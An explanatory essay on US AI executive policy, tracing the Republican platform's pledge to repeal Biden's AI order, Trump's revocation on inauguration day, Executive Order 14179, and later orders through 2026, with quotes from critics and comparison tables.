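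The Washington Examiner treated this as a claim and offered no evidence for it. It reported only that Mayorkas favored AI and thought it was on the "right path" to dealing with risks such as misinformation. Even if Trump was right about Mayorkas, canceling Biden's order would not have stopped the practice. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* pointed out that the order did not deal with content moderation, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated material.

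### The platform pledge

The Republican National Committee's platform committee approved the party's 2024 platform on 8 July, and Broadband Breakfast's *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* (2024) covered the platform's AI pledge the next day. Delegates adopted the platform at the national convention, which opened in Milwaukee on 15 July.

The platform contains two sentences on AI (Republican Party, 2024). In the first, the party promises to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, saying that it hinders AI innovation and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. The second reads: "In its place, Republicans support AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

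Both sentences are in chapter three, "Build the Greatest Economy in History", under the heading "Champion Innovation", between passages on cryptocurrency and space. The platform opens with twenty promises in capital letters, none of which mentions AI. The closest is number 15, which includes cutting "costly and burdensome regulations". AI's absence from these promises suggests that Trump did not put it first among economic issues, though Grant, in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority*, took the pledge's place in the economic chapter as a sign that he did.

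The main argument for repeal shifted from censorship to innovation between Iowa and Milwaukee. Technology investors also became more involved in the campaign during this period. In December 2023 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz said his firm would support "like-minded candidates", and in June 2024 Trump said on a podcast that California's "tech guys" had given him $12 million, as TIME reported. Their support may have influenced the wording, but there is no direct evidence that it did. When Defense One asked why the platform called for repeal, the party gave no further information and the campaign did not reply.

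### Did Biden's order hinder innovation?

Most of Biden's AI order put no duties on private developers. Divyansh Kaushik, a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures, told Defense One that it was largely about "information gathering". Biden also used it to help highly skilled immigrants come to the United States, which most AI companies would have welcomed.

The main exception was the duty to report on the most powerful models. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order led to "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators". His claim is hard to reconcile with the reporting threshold, which almost no model in use had reached.

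Horowitz made a better argument when he objected to regulating "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are arithmetic operations), a reference to the order's computing thresholds. Such a threshold applies to research before anyone has shown that the resulting model is dangerous. It would also have covered more developers as training runs grew, unless the Commerce Department raised it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected mainly to how Biden had made the policy. In R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he argued that the White House should not make AI law "by executive decree". He told Defense One that Biden's order had politicized AI and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation. He was right that an executive order is a weak foundation for lasting policy, since Trump was able to revoke Biden's with an order of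 his own. It is less clear that Biden's order kept Congress from passing a law. In July 2024, TIME counted more than 80 AI bills before Congress and thought none was likely to pass soon, but Congress had also been struggling to agree before Biden acted.

The order had not held back innovation much, on the evidence available in 2024. A source at a technology trade association told Defense One that repeal would probably be "inconsequential" except for the reporting duty, because most deadlines had already passed. The charge that the order hindered innovation is more plausible as a prediction about where federal regulation was heading.

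### Did it impose left-wing ideas?

The platform doesn't list these ideas, but the most likely candidates are the order's civil rights provisions. Calling them "radical" is a political judgment, but they did reflect a difference between the parties. In a fall 2023 Ipsos poll described by Defense One, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, such as safety standards and tests. Republicans were less supportive of its measures on AI in criminal justice and health care.

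The word "imposes" is harder to defend. The civil rights provisions mostly governed what agencies did with AI, and Biden did not tell companies what political views their models could express. The reporting duty concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on the order in the Biden White House, told TIME that it "should be concerning to every American" if Trump's campaign regarded the order's national security safeguards as radical liberal ideas.

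### What critics feared losing

Kaushik warned that without the information Biden's order was collecting, Congress and the agencies would know too little to write good rules later. This was a strong argument for keeping the reporting duty, and it should have appealed even to people who wanted very little regulation, because a government that knows little about a technology is more likely to regulate it badly. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said that without the required tests, agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their own algorithms worked or based decisions on race or sex.

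Other critics worried about the broader direction of policy. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told TIME that scrapping the order would feel like "going back to ground zero". That overstated the effect, since agencies' finished reports and rules would survive a revocation. TIME also noted that most leading developers had agreed at a summit in Seoul to share safety test information voluntarily, which would soften the immediate effect. Kak also distrusted the phrase "human flourishing", which she saw as a departure from established ideas of human rights and civil liberties.

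Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said polls showed that voters in both parties wanted AI safety legislation. A June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. This is evidence of general caution, but it doesn't show that Republicans wanted to keep Biden's AI order.

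### The signing at Capital One Arena

Lovelace (2024) reported in The Washington Times after the election that AI policy experts expected Trump to keep his promise. Trump kept it within hours of taking office, apparently without mentioning it in public.

Trump began addressing supporters at Capital One Arena in Washington at 6:19 p.m. on 20 January 2025, according to the official transcript, *Remarks and a Document Signing Ceremony Following the Inaugural Parade* (Trump, 2025). He announced that he would first revoke "nearly 80 destructive and radical executive actions", then turned to immigration. He told the crowd that the actions would be void in about five minutes, but then discussed windmills, tariffs and the prosecutor Jack Smith before signing.

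Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, announced each document. The first, he said, was "the rescission of 78 Biden-era executive actions". After signing it, Trump signed eight more:

- memoranda freezing new regulations, freezing federal hiring, ordering staff back to the office and telling agencies to bring down the cost of living;
- an order withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement, and a letter notifying the United Nations;
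- an order against federal censorship;
- an order against the "weaponization" of government.

Members of the audience had been calling out for the pens, and at the end Trump threw some to the crowd.

Neither man mentioned AI. Scharf didn't mention it even when he announced the censorship order, the item closest to the other half of the Iowa promise. The official subject index for Trump's remarks has entries for food prices and wind energy but none for AI.

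Reporters had little information at first. Incoming officials had briefed the press that morning without sharing the texts, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs first executive order in front of crowd* said it was "unclear which Biden-era orders are included". ABC's overnight account, *Trump begins slew of executive actions on immigration, economy, other programs* (Faulders, Demissie and colleagues, 2025), singled out the revoked order on reuniting migrant families and mentioned AI only in connection with energy policy, where officials cited an "AI race with China".

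Trump didn't explain why he signed the rescissions first. Revoking 78 of Biden's actions with one signature worked well on stage, and that may have been the only reason. The AI promise probably ended up in the first order because Trump was already planning to sign a list of rescissions, and keeping the promise took only one line on it.

### Why the first order has the second number

The orders' numbers don't follow the sequence of signing. Trump signed the rescissions order first, but it is number 14148. The weaponization order, the last one he signed in the arena, is 14147. The censorship order, signed just before that, is 14149, and the Paris order is 14162.

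The Office of the Federal Register numbers executive orders in sequence after the White House sends it the signed documents. According to the filing note on the White House's text, the office filed the rescissions order at 8:45 a.m. on 27 January, a week after the ceremony. It is not known why the weaponization order came before it in the sequence, but the number doesn't affect an order's legal force.

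### The reasons arrived three days later

Trump gave reasons that were about AI on 23 January 2025, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The White House published a fact sheet with it, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), which says he was "fulfilling his promise". Both documents borrow from the platform:

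| Theme | Platform | Executive Order 14179 | Fact sheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation | "hinders AI Innovation" | "barriers to American AI innovation" | "hinders AI innovation" |
| Objection to Biden's policy | "Radical Leftwing ideas" | No direct equivalent | "onerous and unnecessary government control" |
| What AI should be free from | Not stated | "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" | The same phrase |
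| Goals | "Free Speech and Human Flourishing" | "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" | "free speech and human flourishing", plus the order's goals |

The fact sheet repeats much of the platform's first sentence, including the word "dangerous", but replaces "Radical Leftwing ideas" with government control. This makes the second charge against Biden's order almost the same as the first, that it hindered developers. Neither document gives an example of a requirement that did so.

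The fact sheet also says that the new order "Revokes the Biden AI Executive Order". That is wrong, because Trump had revoked it on 20 January, and the new order itself refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump also writes in section 1 that he is revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", but he doesn't name any. What he ordered was a review:

1. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor had to review immediately everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order.
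2. They had to identify anything that was, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy of sustaining and enhancing US "global AI dominance", or an obstacle to it.
3. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as appropriate and within the law.
4. Where that would take time, agencies had to offer every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

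The fourth step could matter a great deal because repealing a regulation can take months or years, while an agency that already has the power to grant exemptions can use it much sooner. Trump set no deadline for the review as a whole, but he gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

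In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) quoted two critics of Trump's later AI order. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of Biden's science office, called it "backward looking" because agencies would be reviewing programs that were already helping people. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He also said agencies had already frozen work begun under Biden after Monday's revocation, so the one line in the first order was having an effect before Trump had explained it.

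### What came "in its place"

The platform's second sentence promised a replacement, and Trump began to supply one on 23 July 2025, when he released the action plan, a 28-page strategy for scaling back regulation and winning a global race in AI (TIME, 2025). He also signed three orders that day, according to VOV World, an arm of Vietnam's state broadcaster. One required AI models used by the government to show "truthfulness and ideological neutrality". This is the closest he came to the platform's "Free Speech" promise, although it sets a federal standard for model output, which Biden's order had not done.

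The replacement for Biden's safety reporting took longer. Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

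Mitchell describes the final version as narrower than the one Trump postponed. However, Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both describe it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. If that leaked draft was the one Trump was due to sign, the text changed little during the delay.

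Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending government computer systems. Section 3 invites comparison with Biden's AI order. Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to those models.

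| | Biden's AI order, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Which models | Initially, those above a published computing threshold | Those the NSA selects using a classified cyber test |
| Main risks | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |
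| Timing | Ongoing, from planned training onward | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| License to release a model | Not required | Section 3 authorizes no such requirement |

In the text, the 30 days end on the date when a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which could be well before the public gets it. News reports often described the 30 days as a review before a model's release.

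*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp change of direction. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, also describes a shift. Another law firm, Lathrop GPM, stressed that Trump still opposed excessive regulation.

This policy was more cautious than Trump's in January 2025, when he ended federal safety reporting with no replacement ready. It did not restore Biden's policy, though, because developers could decline to take part and the framework covered far fewer risks. It more closely resembled the voluntary testing agreements that the AI Safety Institute had signed with two developers under Biden, with a bigger role for the intelligence agencies. Trump presented it as consistent with his earlier policy, crediting his administration in section 1 with "slashing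 the bureaucratic constraints" of its predecessor. The order mentions neither free speech nor human flourishing.

Trump kept to the voluntary approach that fall. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order replacing the government's term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that technology companies signed a separate accord the same day and that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.
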